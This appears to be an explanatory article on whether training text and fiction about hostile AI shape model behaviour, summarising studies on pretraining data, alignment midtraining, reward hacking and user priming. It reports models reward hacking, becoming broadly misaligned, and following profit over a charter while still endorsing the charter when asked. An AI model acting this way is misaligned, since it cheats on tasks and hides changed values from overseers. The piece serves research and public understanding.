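Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The benefit extended to questions that the added documents didn't cover, and it lasted through post-training. Extra text about bad AIs did little harm at first and didn't worsen the answers to the textbook questions.

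Surprisingly, the model given extra bad examples behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it. But when the bad examples came only near the end of pretraining, the rate of bad behaviour rose to between 67 and 74 per cent, and it was still above 40 per cent after post-training.

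A model choosing at random between the two answers would score 50 per cent. The model trained on ordinary text scored not far from that before post-training, so it showed little preference for harmful answers. The test also shows only which answer a model picks, not what it would do with a real email account. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of most kinds because of the cost, and they did not use the more elaborate post-training that leading companies use.

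The filter removed ordinary discussion of AI along with fiction about hostile AI, so the experiment can't settle the question about science fiction either. A cleaner experiment would remove only the fiction about hostile AI and leave news and research in place.

Tice and colleagues also tested fiction closer to what campaigners for hopeful stories have in mind. They trained models on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the short, direct documents, and the paper calls the result negative. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, which have little in common with a choice about whether to deceive one's developers. Anthropic had better results with stories, but it used larger models and wrote its stories around the principles it wanted to teach. The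 feature film of *The Gifted* would probably resemble the rewritten novels more than the short documents or Anthropic's stories.

### How easily the lesson wears off

Two studies from September 2026 give reasons to doubt that such training changes models very deeply. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters to choose ships for imaginary trade routes. They first gave a model 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

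The researchers then repeated the second step after changing 164 of the examples (2 per cent) so that the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to cheat can become misaligned more broadly. Jose and Stastny added documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to break the link between cheating and broader misalignment. The models spoke well of reward hacking, but they still became broadly misaligned once they had learned to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can give a model new associations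 fairly predictably but do not easily override old ones. The association between AI and rebellion is presumably one of the old ones.

Neither study tested hopeful fiction. Baines and colleagues caution that companies may use better methods than the study could reproduce. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further training, but that training was aimed at making the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

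### What users expect of a chatbot

Stories could also affect an AI system through the people who use it. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) describes an experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about them, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a system based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

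According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 per cent of people told that a chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79 per cent of those told it was neutral, but only 44 per cent of those told it was manipulative. People who thought it cared rated its advice more highly. They also wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer. Conversations with people who expected manipulation grew more negative. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, because GPT-3 could respond better to a user's tone.

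Scientific American goes further than the experiment when it suggests that fiction may bring about the worst in AI by leading people to expect it. The participants read a statement about the chatbot in front of them, not a novel, and a gloomier conversation is very different from a machine that deceives or disobeys. Most of those who were warned did not believe the warning, so a film they saw years ago might well have less effect.

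The hopeful statement also has risks. Someone who believes a chatbot cares about them may follow its bad advice, and the researchers point out that a company could use such statements to make a system look more capable than it is. For someone worried about enfeeblement, the trusting group is more troubling.

### Whether writers need to change their stories

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called for experiments on the problem and for AI companies to act quickly if the results confirmed it. His concern included safety research, since a blog post arguing that powerful models will have bad goals is also training text. But he told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

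One reader of Turner's post doubted that writers who censored themselves would make any difference among trillions of tokens. Rough arithmetic supports this. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or one part in four million of the web text that Tice and colleagues started with. They added good examples equal in length to about 40,000 such novels. AI systems wrote all of these examples, as they did Anthropic's stories, so a developer that wants more good machines in its training text doesn't have to wait for new films or novels.

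Another reader feared that people would use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warns about AI, claiming that the warnings are the real danger. The evidence gives that claim little support. Extra text about bad AIs did limited damage unless it came late in training, when the developer controls what goes in. A developer can also filter a particular article out of the training data, such as a detailed guide to how companies monitor their models, and people can still read it. And many of the good examples that Tice and colleagues used had to describe a harmful action, because they show an AI considering it and rejecting it.

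It would be a lot to ask novelists to portray AI more positively. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who allege that companies trained AI on their work without permission or payment. Those authors could fairly object to being told that the same work should have been more optimistic.

Ed Finn, who worked on the MIT experiment and teaches at Arizona State University, is more enthusiastic about stories. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (November 2026), Finn compares AI companies to parents who tell a toddler about every bad decision in history and only occasionally about something going right. He thinks models, like people, need a better "imagination diet". He reads Anthropic's results as evidence that a model needs examples of someone acting on values as well as statements of them. Baines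 and colleagues similarly found that their models learned a rule better from documents that showed a model following it than from descriptions of it.

The comparison with parents is less helpful on what to do next, because a developer can do something like removing a frightening film from a child's memory or adding 12,000 bedtime stories in an afternoon, and parents can't. Finn doesn't expect a conscience to be any easier to instil in machines than in people. He is also concerned with the stories that shape people's own imaginations, and that part of his argument would hold even if no model learned anything from *The Terminator*.

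Leaving the stories to developers has a drawback, because developers then decide what a good AI does. A company that generates thousands of stories about admirable AIs settles many questions, such as whether an AI should tell an old man's daughter about his heart pills, and the father and daughter may never learn that the company made that decision.
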